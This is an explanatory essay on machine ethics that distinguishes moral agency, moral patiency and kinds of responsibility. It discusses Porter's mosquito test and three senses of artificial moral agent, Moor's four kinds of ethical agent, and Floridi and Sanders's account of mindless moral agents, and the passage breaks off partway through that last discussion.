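# Moral relevance, moral agency and moral responsibility in machine ethics

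## What do "agent", "moral agent" and "responsible" mean in this debate?

Machine ethics is a branch of applied ethics that studies how machines ought to behave, whether any of them could be a moral agent, and whether a machine could ever be responsible for what it does. The wider ethics of AI is mostly about what people do to one another with the technology, through surveillance, manipulation or biased decisions. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI systems first as objects, the tools that humans make and use, and then as subjects, to which ethics itself applies. He places machine ethics under subjects.

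Most of the discussion concerns autonomous systems, which are machines that act in the world without direct human control of each action. A driverless car is the usual example. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) also imagines a lifting robot in a care home that adapts its pressure and speed to each resident, and one day wrenches a man's shoulders and wrists.

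Machine ethics has an engineering half and a philosophical half. Engineers, often working with ethicists, try to build machines that take ethical considerations into account when selecting an action. Porter lists attempts that draw on utilitarianism, Kant, deontic logic (a formal logic of obligation and permission), reasoning from past cases and virtue ethics. All were still prototypes when she wrote. Philosophers ask whether an advanced machine could be a moral agent, bear responsibility or have rights. An engineer can make a machine behave better without taking a view on those questions, but people do confuse the two projects. Porter notes that some practitioners think a machine deserves to be called a moral agent simply because it takes morally correct actions.

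### Agents

Suppose something knocks a woman over on a pavement and she breaks her wrist. It could be a gust of wind, a large dog, a toddler on a scooter, an adult who shoves her, or a driverless car that mounts the kerb. The injury is the same each time, but almost everybody asks whether the adult did wrong, and nobody asks that about the wind. Semler (2025) opens *On Artificial Moral Agency* with a similar case, in which "Tommy" destroys a house and may turn out to be a gust of wind, a giraffe, a human or an AI system. She argues that what we should think of Tommy depends on whether Tommy is a moral agent.

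The word "agent" has several meanings even without "moral" in front of it. In the widest sense, an agent is anything that affects other things, which includes the wind and nearly everything else. The earliest known English use, in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, meant a force capable of acting on matter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*.

Writers on artificial agents mostly use a narrower but still undemanding sense of "agent", in which an agent affects its surroundings and its behaviour aims at a goal. A dog is an agent in this sense, but the wind is not. A driverless car is also an agent, because its designers give it an objective or reward function, a mathematical quantity that its behaviour serves to increase. Porter is willing to call autonomous systems agents in this sense, but leaves open whether they are agents in any richer sense.

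Even the boundaries of the thin sense are disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency, which requires a unified thing, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal. The account also requires the thing to maintain itself through its own metabolism, so bacteria qualify but artificial systems do not. Anyone who drops the metabolic requirement, as Porter in effect does, can still count the car as an agent.

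Philosophers of action usually mean something more demanding by "agent". On the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. In the simplest version, the reason consists of a desire and a belief. The adult wanted the woman out of his way and believed that a shove would do it. The wind had no intentions, so it does not count as an agent in this sense. Agents also do things unintentionally, but only by doing something they intended to do. If someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still her action because she intended to turn on the light.

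Davidson also proposed a causal theory of intentional action, on which the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions must cause the movement in the right way. His example of the wrong way is a climber who intends to loosen his grip on a rope to rid himself of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him so badly that his hand slackens. His intention caused the loosening, but he did not loosen his grip intentionally. Similarly, finding an intention-like state in a car among the causes of the collision would not be enough to show that the car acted intentionally.

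Whether the car has beliefs and desires depends partly on what beliefs and desires are. Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe them whenever doing so helps to predict behaviour, and on that view there is no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to a machine. Realists hold that having them requires the right internal states with the right representational contents, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have any such states.

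### Moral patients

The woman with the broken wrist is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Semler describes patients as recipients and agents as actors. Most debate about moral patients has concerned foetuses, animals and the environment, and more recently AI.

A thing can matter as a source of harm without mattering as a victim. A car can be a source of harm just by having the power to hurt someone, but to be a victim it would need interests that could be damaged, which on some views requires sentience, the capacity to feel. If a collision dents the car, its owner has lost something, but nobody has wronged the car. Porter uses the term "morally relevant agent" for a goal-directed thing, such as a malarial mosquito, that can harm members of the moral community, whatever its reasons. The term leaves open whether anyone owes that thing consideration.

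How the moral agents and the moral patients relate as groups is a further question. Semler takes from Floridi and Sanders a list of the five logical possibilities:

- Nothing is both a moral agent and a moral patient.
- Some things are only agents, some are only patients, and some are both.
- Every patient is an agent, but some agents are not patients.
- Every agent is a patient, but some patients are not agents.
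- The agents and the patients are exactly the same things.

Ordinary cases rule out most of these. A healthy adult is both an agent and a patient, so the groups overlap. A baby is a patient but not an agent, so not every patient is an agent, and the two groups are not identical. It is still an open question whether something could be an agent without being a patient. The common view is that nothing could. Semler sees no immediately obvious reason to rule out such an agent, and she points out that the common view needs an argument. One possible argument is that sentience makes something a patient and moral agency also requires sentience, so all moral agents are patients. But whether moral agency requires sentience is exactly what is disputed in the case of machines, and Semler herself denies that it does.

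### Responsibility

"Responsible" has at least four meanings that bear on the broken wrist. Causal responsibility means being a cause, or a salient part of the cause, so the wind can be causally responsible. Role responsibility is an obligation that comes with a position, as when a lawyer has a responsibility to a client, or the toddler's father has a responsibility to watch where the scooter is going. Someone is legally responsible if the law makes them liable, and the consequences range from compensation to prison. Moral responsibility, as Porter uses the term, means being answerable for something in a way that makes one open to praise and blame.

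These often occur together, so people confuse them, but any of them can occur without moral responsibility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but it is doubtful that she is to blame. The law can go further than morality. Hornsby (1998), in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, mentions strict liability among the legal ideas that make people responsible for effects they did nothing intentional to produce. Conversely, Porter observes that parents can be morally responsible for the results of a young child's mischief although the child was the primary cause. She thinks that moral responsibility requires some causal contribution, but not necessarily a large one. So "the car was responsible for the accident" can be true as a remark about causes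 without settling whom to blame.

Moral responsibility may come in several kinds. Gary Watson, replying to Susan Wolf, distinguished attributability from accountability. Conduct is attributable to a person when it comes from what she values and so shows something about where she stands morally. Holding her accountable also involves making demands on her and treating her adversely when she fails to meet them, which raises questions of fairness. Watson gives the example of someone whose squalid circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult to develop respect for the standards in question. His cruelty may be attributable to him, but it may still be unfair to hold him fully accountable for it.

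Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third kind of responsibility. He holds that attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns their judgments about what is worth doing, and accountability concerns their regard for other people. We can ask whether the man who shoved the woman showed himself to be a bully, whether he can say what he thought justified the shove, and whether he disregarded her in a way that she may fairly resent.

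Smith (2012) rejects this division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper with the same main title. She argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that to be morally responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. In her view, what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others. They disagree sharply about a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her love reflects on who she is even though it would be pointless to ask her to justify it. Smith replies that the love does rest on reasons, which lie in the mother and son's shared history, and that a woman who had given the baby up at birth would presumably not feel it. Smith admits that she sees no way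 to settle the disagreement by argument.

If Smith is right, deciding whether a machine is responsible means asking whether it makes sense to demand a justification from it. If Shoemaker is right, a being might be responsible in one way and not in another, as he thinks some psychopaths are, so a plain yes or no about the machine could mislead. Porter's usage adds a complication. She borrows "responsibility as attributability" from T. M. Scanlon and counts being rightly called upon to answer for a harm as part of it, whereas Shoemaker would separate the two.

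An agent can escape blame through an excuse or an exemption. The distinction comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", and the usual names for it come from Watson. A man who shoves the woman because someone is threatening to shoot him has an excuse. He is still someone from whom others can demand proper regard, and they would have resented it if he had shoved her freely. An infant is exempt because it makes no sense to demand proper regard from one. Strawson thought we take an objective attitude towards exempt agents, regarding them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". People treat a dog that knocks someone over, or a faulty machine, in roughly this way.

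Porter ties the distinction to four conditions that someone must normally meet to be morally responsible for a harm. They must have the right general capacities, such as the ability to reason, and they must have been a causal factor in the harm, had control, and known what they were doing. On her account, people who lack the capacities or the causal role are exempt, while those who lack control or knowledge are excused. (Porter added the causal role; Watson did not treat its absence as grounds for exemption.) It is widely agreed that today's driverless cars lack the capacities and so are exempt. If the people who built and used the car have excuses, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

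### Moral agents

Many philosophers define a moral agent as anything that can be morally responsible. Porter instead counts anything that can respond to moral reasons as a moral agent, including children and some animals. She thinks responsibility also requires further capacities, such as awareness of what one is doing and some foresight of the consequences.

Semler finds "moral agent" used in at least eight senses. It can mean an entity that is expected to meet moral standards, has moral obligations, is accountable, is subject to praise and blame, has moral worth, acts competently in moral matters, is autonomous, or is answerable to others. She claims only that an entity could, it seems, meet at least some of these descriptions without meeting others, and she proposes distinguishing "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be wrong, from fully responsible ones. A single definition can obscure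 such differences. Vinit Haksar, for instance, defines moral agents as those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, then adds that they are accountable, have duties and are open to praise and blame, without making clear whether a moral agent must have all of these features or only some.

"Artificial moral agent" is even more ambiguous, because computer scientists use the term too. Some writers use it for a machine that operates in morally sensitive settings or behaves as if it were a moral agent, without claiming that it is one. Semler calls these views separatist. Others, whom she calls revisionist, change the definition of moral agency so that machines can meet it. The largest group keeps the traditional concept and debates whether a machine could satisfy it.

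In one of the eight uses, a moral agent is something that acts competently in moral matters, and in another it is something subject to praise and blame. A driverless car might give way to ambulances, slow down outside schools and brake for pedestrians more reliably than most human drivers. One person calls it a moral agent because it handles these situations competently. Another disagrees because it would be absurd to blame the car if it hit someone. They could agree on every fact about how the car works and still contradict each other, because they mean different things by "moral agent", and no further test of the car would help. They would have a real disagreement, about what moral competence requires, if the second person also denied that the car is competent in moral matters because it tracks obstacles and road signs without grasping why it is bad to run someone over.

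## Why is a malarial mosquito not a moral agent?

A female *Anopheles* mosquito finds a sleeping child by the child's breath, smell and warmth. It pierces the skin and drinks, and if it carries malaria parasites, some pass into the child with its saliva. The child may die. The mosquito has caused terrible harm, but hardly anyone would say it acted immorally.

Porter bases her mosquito test on this reaction. The test requires any account of moral agency to exclude mosquitoes. She points out that the mosquito has several features people look for in an agent. Its biting is goal-directed and even "minimally intentional", and the mosquito is plausibly sentient to a minimal degree. But it does not act for moral reasons, so she thinks it would be ludicrous to call the bite immoral.

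She pairs the mosquito with a spider from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing his example, explains that a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs, which serve to get it from one place to another. A spider that a draught blows across the table also moves, but it does not do anything. Frankfurt thought that the same contrast exists in people, between walking down the stairs and falling down them. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of teaching slides, quotes his remark that there are "numerous agents besides ourselves". So we cannot excuse the mosquito by saying that the bite merely happened to it, because biting is something it does.

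The mosquito is also a stronger candidate for agency than the machines Porter has in mind, because she assumes that autonomous systems have less intention and sentience than an insect. If having goals and being able to hurt people made a driverless car a moral agent, it would make the mosquito one too. Adding that the car has internal states that work rather like intentions would not separate the two, since she is willing to grant the mosquito those as well.

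A machine could still surpass a mosquito by assessing how its own actions affect moral patients. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write on how to build ethical machines, describe systems that do this as having "functional morality." Mosquitoes make no such assessment, so this account passes the test of excluding them. A bad account of moral agency could exclude them too, so passing doesn't show that this one is correct.

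If the mosquito feels something, feeling is not enough for moral agency. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consciousness is not necessary either. He holds that moral agents must be intentional, autonomous and responsive to moral reasons, meaning that they can recognise such reasons and change their behaviour in response. He and Porter therefore agree on what the mosquito lacks.

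### The three senses

When people ask whether a machine could be an artificial moral agent, they may have any of three things in mind. Porter numbers them:

- Sense-1: an autonomous system is a "morally relevant agent" if it can harm someone who belongs to the moral community.
- Sense-2: an autonomous system is a moral agent if it can act morally.
- Sense-3: an autonomous system is one participant among many in a "multi-agent moral system", where the agents' separate actions can together harm people in that community.

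The moral community is, roughly, everyone whose treatment matters morally. Sense-3 is about harm that many agents produce together, so the list does not go from harm to moral action to responsibility. Responsibility is a further status that is not on the list.

Suppose that two hundred driverless cars turn down the same narrow street to avoid a traffic jam. An ambulance cannot get through, and the patient inside dies. No single car blocked the ambulance, because the street would still have been full if any one of them had stayed away. Each car is a participant in Sense-3, and we can say so before deciding whether anybody is to blame. Sense-3 also depends on the situation in a way that Sense-2 does not. If one of those cars were driving alone across an empty moor, its design would be the same, but it would not be contributing to any combined harm.

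Porter thinks that autonomous systems already fit Sense-1 and Sense-3, as long as "agent" means only something that has effects and pursues a goal. She considers it an open question whether they fit Sense-2. Fitting Sense-1 does not settle this, because a malarial mosquito is a morally relevant agent but does not act for moral reasons.

### Why responsibility depends on Sense-2

According to Porter, moral agency is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. She attributes the common habit of equating the two to the influence of Locke, Hume and Kant, who had rich conceptions of moral agency. For Kant, moral agents can act for the sake of the moral law, while for Hume they have a reflective moral sensibility and a capacity for sympathy. A being with these capacities already has much of what responsibility requires.

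For Porter, a moral agent only has to be able to respond to moral reasons, which she thinks requires intentional agency. A three-year-old who gives her biscuit to her crying brother seems to qualify, but we would not hold her responsible for her conduct as we would an adult. Porter expects a responsible agent also to have awareness and foresight, to control its actions in the light of reasons, and to recognise that other people may resent what it does or be grateful for it.

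Corporations and public bodies are a less familiar example. Porter finds it plausible that a national health regulator can approve a vaccine in response to a moral reason, such as the health of citizens. But she denies that the regulator itself is morally responsible, because the understanding behind the decision belongs to the individuals who made it. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue instead that a group can be responsible in its own right, because it can form judgments about the value of its options and control which one it chooses. Both sides could accept that responding to moral reasons is not enough for responsibility, since they disagree about whether groups meet the further conditions.

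According to one argument, blame requires moral agency. When we blame someone, part of our complaint is that they ignored something they should have taken into account, such as the pain they were causing. It makes no sense to direct this complaint at a being that could never take such things into account.

If that is right, a machine that is not a moral agent in Sense-2 is exempt from responsibility, however much harm it does alone or with other machines. A machine that is a moral agent in this sense might be responsible, but only if it has the further capacities. So Porter must examine Sense-2 before she can say whether a machine could share responsibility with the people who delegate tasks to it.

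Psychopaths may be a problem for the claim that responsibility requires moral agency. Shoemaker holds that some of them have too little regard for others to be accountable, although their cruelty can still be attributable to them. If such a person cannot respond to moral reasons at all, then attributability, the kind of responsibility Porter is mainly interested in, does not require moral agency. She could reply that psychopaths' grasp of moral reasons is impaired but not absent. That may well be true of many psychopaths, but if it were false of even a few whose cruelty is attributable to them, she would have to weaken her claim.

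### What counts as a moral reason?

The statement that the mosquito "is not acting for moral reasons" does not by itself rule out moral agency. A burglar who hits a sleeping man to get at his safe is acting for money, not for moral reasons, but he is still a moral agent because he could have left the man alone for the man's own sake. The mosquito could not refrain from biting on the grounds that malaria kills children. So Sense-2 has to concern what an agent is capable of, as Porter's definition does, and not its motive in a particular case.

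This still does not explain what a moral reason is. Porter says that reasons are considerations that count in favour of an action, and that moral ones concern others. The girl with the biscuit has a reason of this kind if her brother's distress moves her. But she may have no idea of duty, in which case she has not yet acted morally on a Kantian view. Porter notes that the philosopher Michael McKenna also requires more, because he thinks that moral agents must understand moral predicates such as "wrong". The mosquito meets none of these standards, so the example does not help us choose between them.

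A honeybee would be a harder case. A worker bee that stings a mammal to defend the hive usually dies, yet few people would call her a moral agent. If she is not one, then helping others to one's own detriment is not enough for moral agency. How the behaviour comes about must also matter, for instance whether the animal can notice another's need and adjust to it or only has a fixed, evolved response. Porter says that she would happily call a mosquito a moral agent if it could learn to put others first. Requiring learning presumably excludes the bee's sting, but nothing in the mosquito test justifies that requirement.

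### Relevant, considerable and merely dangerous

Being "morally relevant" is different from being "morally considerable", or what philosophers usually call a moral patient, though the two are easily confused. A mosquito can clearly harm a child, but it is controversial whether anything we do to the mosquito matters for the mosquito's own sake.

Some of the controversy is about whether insects have experiences. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) reported on the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, whose signatories see "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in many invertebrates, including insects. An opinion piece in The Transmitter called the declaration a "broad overstatement" that could hurt research. The question is hard to settle partly because an animal can detect and avoid damage without feeling anything,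 which biologists call nociception. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, distinguish nociception from pain but think at least some insects might plausibly also feel pain.

Biocentrists hold that every living organism matters morally for its own sake, so the mosquito could count even if it feels nothing. In *Alleviating the burden of malaria with gene drive technologies?*, de Graeff, Jongsma and Bredenoord (2023) apply the philosopher Paul Taylor's biocentric theory to gene drives, which spread a chosen genetic change through a wild population and could alter or eradicate malaria mosquitoes. They conclude that a principle of self-defence could override a biocentrist's objections to modifying the mosquitoes if certain conditions are met. People can defend themselves against a threat without blaming it, so a biocentrist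 can give the mosquito moral standing and still deny that it is a moral agent.

In the interview study *Experts' moral views on gene drive technologies*, one participant asked how anybody could think mosquitoes important enough to forgo saving 500,000 lives a year, but also thought there must be some way to respect both. This dilemma is about moral patients, and it would be just as hard if mosquitoes never harmed anyone and we had to kill them for some other reason.

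The word "agent" in Sense-1 also matters. A rock that falls on a tent can kill a sleeper, as a mosquito can, so the ability to cause harm does not distinguish them. In the widest sense of "agent", which includes the wind, the rock would be a morally relevant agent too. Porter can exclude it only because she has a narrower sense in mind, in which agents have goals. The mosquito has a goal in this sense, since it keeps looking for a way in when we hang a net over the bed, but the rock has none.

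Sense-1 requires an agent to have a goal and the capacity to do harm, but the harm need not be the goal. The mosquito seeks blood and transmits the parasite incidentally. Likewise, a driverless car that hits a child may only have been trying to reach the supermarket. The condition is weak, but things that meet it call for different precautions from rocks because they may find their way around obstacles.

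### Does the test beg the question?

On a view close to that of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, a moral agent is anything that brings about moral good or evil, whatever its motives. Someone who holds this view can say that the mosquito is a moral agent and that Porter has assumed the opposite. This objection would be fair if Porter's only reason for excluding the mosquito were that moral agents by definition act for moral reasons, because Porter would then be using that definition to refute a different one.

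The best reply is that we can be confident the mosquito is not a moral agent without first accepting Porter's explanation. People can tell that a joke is not funny without having a theory of humour. Similarly, philosophers who disagree about moral agency can exclude the mosquito for different reasons, such as that it does not understand what it is doing or that it cannot reflect. Brey (2014), a philosopher of technology, describes the standard notion of a moral agent as a being that is capable of acting morally and that others expect to do so. The mosquito fails the second condition, which does not mention motives, because nobody expects a mosquito to behave well. Anyone who wants to count it as a moral agent is therefore proposing to change the concept, and ought to say what we would gain.

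We can deal with machines that do harm on their own without a wider concept of moral agency, though the need to deal with them is the usual argument for one. Brey's structural ethics gives artefacts important moral roles without making them moral agents, and he argues that it has all the benefits of the wider concept. Porter similarly thinks it is enough to call autonomous systems morally relevant agents that can operate without direct human control. A health minister can treat mosquitoes as one of the worst threats to her country and spend her whole budget on nets without thinking that they are moral agents. If we did call mosquitoes moral agents, we would need a new name for beings whose conduct we can sensibly criticise, and people would then ask whether that name applied to machines.

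A defender of the motive-free view might point out that the right action can come from a bad motive. A man who pulls a child out of a canal only because he hopes for a reward has still done the right thing. Porter can agree, because her definition is about what the man is capable of, and he could have rescued the child for the child's sake.

This defence of the mosquito test works only against accounts that count the mosquito as a moral agent. Another account could define a moral agent as anything that reliably follows moral rules, whatever makes it do so. A mosquito does not follow moral rules, so this account passes the test even though it does not mention motives either. To reject it, Porter needs an independent argument that acting for moral reasons matters.

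### Seven cases

The table applies these distinctions to seven things that might injure someone. "Participant" means a participant in Sense-3, when other agents are present. In cells marked "yes (disputed)" or "no (disputed)", the first word is Porter's answer.

| Case | Morally relevant agent (Sense-1) | Can act for moral reasons (Sense-2) | Participant (Sense-3) | Morally responsible | Moral patient |
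|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | No | No | No | No | No |
| Malarial mosquito | Yes | No | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Thermostat | Disputed | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Driverless car | Yes (disputed) | No (disputed) | Yes (disputed) | No | No |
| Guard dog | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Young child | Yes | Yes (disputed) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Healthy adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

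The thermostat is a difficult case because it is unclear how little a thing can do and still have a goal. A thermostat in a newborn baby's incubator corrects the temperature whenever it drifts, and it may kill the baby if its sensor sticks. Porter thinks something can have a goal without striving for it, which makes it hard to say that the thermostat has none. Barandiaran and colleagues' metabolic requirement would exclude both the thermostat and the car, but not the mosquito.

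Whether the mosquito falls under Sense-3 depends on what counts as a "multi-agent moral system". Many mosquitoes biting one person after another can sustain an epidemic that no single mosquito could. They belong to such a system if it only needs agents whose actions combine to harm people, but not if its participants must also have some part in a shared moral life.

The dispute about the guard dog is partly about whether it has beliefs, desires and intentions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions. Davidson thought only beings with language have beliefs and desires. Others, including Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, think we may ascribe such states to animals when this best explains their behaviour. Kim Sterelny has argued that a simpler drive can sometimes explain the behaviour just as well as a desire. If a dog has no beliefs, desires or intentions, it is not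 an intentional agent and so cannot act for moral reasons in Porter's sense.

Suppose a dog bites an intruder but lets go when he screams. It might be responding to his pain, or its trainer might have taught it to release at a loud noise. We could learn more by seeing whether it also lets go of a man who is hurt but silent, and whether it keeps biting when a car alarm goes off. Porter allows that some animals can set aside their own goals for the sake of others. *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life* takes the opposite view, that moral action requires rational reflection and that only humans are capable of it. But a three-year-old does little rational reflection, so this standard may exclude her as well as the dog.

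Even if the dog were a moral agent, that would not settle whether the car is one. *Probing Networked Agency* (Balogh, 2019) challenges an analogy between dogs and machines that John Sullins drew in a paper on when a robot is a moral agent. Trainers shape a dog's behaviour much as engineers shape a car's, but the dog also has fears and attachments that no trainer gave it, and these might be why it helps someone.

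The young child matters most to Porter's claim that moral agency is not sufficient for responsibility, because hers is the only row with a yes under Sense-2 and a no under responsibility. If McKenna is right that moral agents must understand words like "wrong", a child too young to understand them is not a moral agent, even when she gives away her biscuit. Porter would then have to rely on an older child, who knows that hitting is wrong but cannot yet control her temper or foresee much of what will happen. But many parents would hold that child at least a little responsible.

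## Is causing good or harm enough to make a machine a moral agent?

Machines often do good or harm. A smoke alarm can save a family and a faulty boiler can poison one, but hardly anybody thinks either machine is morally good or bad. Some writers on machine ethics nevertheless define ethical or moral agents largely by their effects, though only some of these writers claim that machines are moral agents in the sense philosophers usually intend.

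### Four kinds of ethical agent

In 2009 the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorted machines into types that people in the field still use:

- An ethical impact agent has ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So are the robot jockeys that ride camels in Qatar, because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders.
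- An implicit ethical agent has a design that takes account of ethical considerations, usually safety or security. Examples are cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, and the devices that warn pilots when the ground or another aircraft is too close.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can find a reasonable course when principles conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting, are of this type.
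- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements too, but it also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

An ethical impact agent does not have to do any good. Moor imagines a program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year. It works properly until the end of 1999 and then treats 2000 as earlier than 1999. He says it changes from an ethical impact agent into an unethical one, although its code stays the same.

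Ethical impact agents fall roughly under Sense-1. The fit is loose because Sense-1 concerns harm, whereas Moor also counts benefits, and because Porter's agents have goals, whereas an ethical impact agent can be a digital watch, which only keeps time. Implicit ethical agents also fall under Sense-1. The designers of a cash machine may have cared about customers' savings, but the machine would pay out the wrong amount if they had programmed it to. Full ethical agents can act for moral reasons, so they meet Sense-2 and have much of what responsibility requires. Machines of any type can fall under Sense-3 if they contribute to a harm that many agents produce together.

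Explicit ethical agents are harder to classify. Moor thinks of them as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", which sounds like Sense-2. But he requires only that the robot receive the necessary information and process it acceptably. He compares it to a chess computer, which counts as playing well because it makes good moves, even though it isn't conscious. A winning chess move wins even if the player's hand slipped, whereas Sense-2 depends heavily on why an agent acted. So an explicit ethical agent meets Sense-2 only if processing ethical information in the right way amounts to acting for moral reasons.

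Moor proposes judging an explicit ethical agent's competence by the justifications it gives for its decisions. Language models can now produce long justifications, but people still dispute whether these explain what the models do. Moor does not think we would blame an explicit ethical agent that went wrong, though we could call it causally responsible and repair it.

The boundaries between the types have changed. Moor thought sophisticated explicit ethical agents existed only in fiction, but Müller gives the simpler example of a system that uses formal methods to estimate utility. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) redefines both ends of the scale. Its ethical impact agents do no significant reasoning but serve an ethical purpose, as a fitness tracker does, and its full moral agents can decide their own criteria of right and wrong. This last condition differs from Sense-2.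 On Porter's account, the three-year-old who gives away her biscuit acts for a moral reason, but she cannot work out her own criteria. Conversely, a machine might generate criteria unrelated to anyone's welfare.

Tolmeijer et al. (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines a moral agent and that his types do not mark technical differences between systems. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) argues that the gaps between the types are uneven. The step from ethical impact agents to implicit ones is small, the step to explicit ones is much bigger, and "a huge gulf" separates explicit agents from full ethical agents. Building better explicit agents may therefore bring us no nearer to full ones.

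### Moral agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that some machines are moral agents and that a machine does not need a mind to be one.

Floridi and Sanders begin with levels of abstraction. Suppose a collector, a mechanic and an economist are discussing a second-hand car. The collector mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner, the mechanic its replacement engine, and the economist the price of spare parts. Each describes the car at a different level of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are variables that each represent a feature of the thing being described. Floridi and Sanders think that we cannot say whether something is an agent until we have chosen a level. They deny that all answers are therefore equally good, because some levels suit a given purpose better than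 others.

If all we observe is that a thing has effects, an earthquake is as much an agent as a person is. Floridi and Sanders therefore choose a level at which an agent must show three features:

- Interactivity: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its state without directly responding to something outside it.
- Adaptability: the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

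They then call an action "morally qualifiable" if it can cause moral good or evil, and call an agent a moral agent if it can perform such an action. The definition does not include motives, understanding or free will.

Floridi and Sanders use email filters as one of their examples. A doctor's surgery might have a filter that sorts 2,000 messages a week. We can see which messages arrive, where the filter puts them and how the staff correct it, but not its code. The filter is interactive because the messages affect what it does and it affects which messages the staff read. It is autonomous because it sorts the doubtful messages again every night, even though nothing new has arrived. It is adaptable because it stops treating letters from the local hospital as junk after the receptionist has rescued several. It can also do serious harm by hiding a biopsy result, so it is a moral agent on this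 definition.

To say whether the filter is a good or an evil one, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function. This takes the values of the observables and returns a number, which must stay within a tolerance that people have agreed in advance. For a filter, the number could be the percentage of messages that it puts in the wrong place:

threshold value = 100 × (misfiled messages ÷ all messages)

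Suppose the surgery sets the tolerance at 1%. If the filter misfiles 14 of its 2,000 messages, the value is 0.7% and the filter is morally good. If it misfiles 30, the value is 1.5% and the filter is morally evil.

But one of the 14 might be the biopsy result, and all 30 might be advertisements. The surgery could get a more sensible answer by counting a biopsy result as several hundred advertisements, but somebody would have to choose that weighting. Floridi and Sanders say that people use their ethical judgement to set the tolerance. The calculation is a reasonable way to state a safety standard for filters, but a much less convincing measure of the filter's own goodness, since all the moral judgement in it comes from the staff.

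The choice of level causes another difficulty. Floridi and Sanders discuss Menace, Donald Michie's matchbox machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board, and the coloured beads inside it for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose each move, removes the beads used in a lost game and adds more after a win. If we watch many games, Menace seems to change how it plays, so it is adaptable and counts as an agent. If we look inside the boxes, we find a fixed rule for drawing and replacing beads, so at that level Menace is not adaptable and not an agent.

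The same is true of the filter, which is a moral agent to the receptionist but may not be one to a programmer who reads its code. Floridi and Sanders accept this. As Sullins notes in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), people would not count as agents either if we could observe only the mechanical workings of their bodies. So a neurologist who sees only mechanisms seems to have chosen the wrong level for deciding whether her patient is a moral agent. But then we need a reason to think that the receptionist's level is right for the filter. Floridi and Sanders say that it suits most modern software because users cannot see the code. That explains why people treat the filter as they do, but not knowing how something works is a poor reason to call it a moral agent.

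### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a piece of software. They avoid doing so by separating accountability from responsibility. In their usage, an agent is accountable for a morally good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be responsible as well, it must have the right intentional states, such as knowing what it is doing. Accountability in this sense requires much less than it does for Watson or Shoemaker, for whom it involves making demands on someone. It is close to causal responsibility, but only agents can have it, and only for outcomes that matter morally.

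Floridi and Sanders think that philosophers have too readily assumed that all moral assessment is about whom to praise or blame. If a filter at a doctor's surgery keeps losing hospital letters, the staff can repair it, disconnect it or delete it, and Floridi and Sanders regard these as ways of censuring an artificial agent. They also see an advantage in not having to find a guilty person every time, because large teams write software, often using components from elsewhere, and programs can interact in ways that none of their makers could foresee.

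A mosquito seems to meet Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent. It is interactive because it detects a sleeper's breath and bites. It is autonomous because an internal clock makes it active at dusk even when it is kept in the dark. It is plausibly adaptable because some mosquitoes can learn to avoid a smell paired with a shock. Its bite can also kill. Floridi and Sanders might accept this result, since they already count search-and-rescue dogs as moral agents while allowing that the search is only a game to the dog. But anyone who accepts Porter's mosquito test will think they have defined moral relevance instead of moral agency.

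Porter argues that they slide from one meaning of "source" to another. The filter is the causal source of the lost letter, but they treat it as a moral source, as if the loss came from its own practical reasoning. One of their own examples suggests that she is right. Oedipus killed his father without recognizing him, and they say he was accountable but not responsible for this evil. But he had tried to avoid killing his father, so he was able to act for moral reasons. His case shows that a moral agent may not be responsible for what he does, but not that something unable to respond to moral reasons can be a moral agent.

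Another of their arguments imagines that we watch two hospital carers through a security camera. One kills a patient, and the other cures her. One carer is human and the other is a machine, and both are interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Floridi and Sanders say that if we cannot tell which is the machine, we should call both moral agents.

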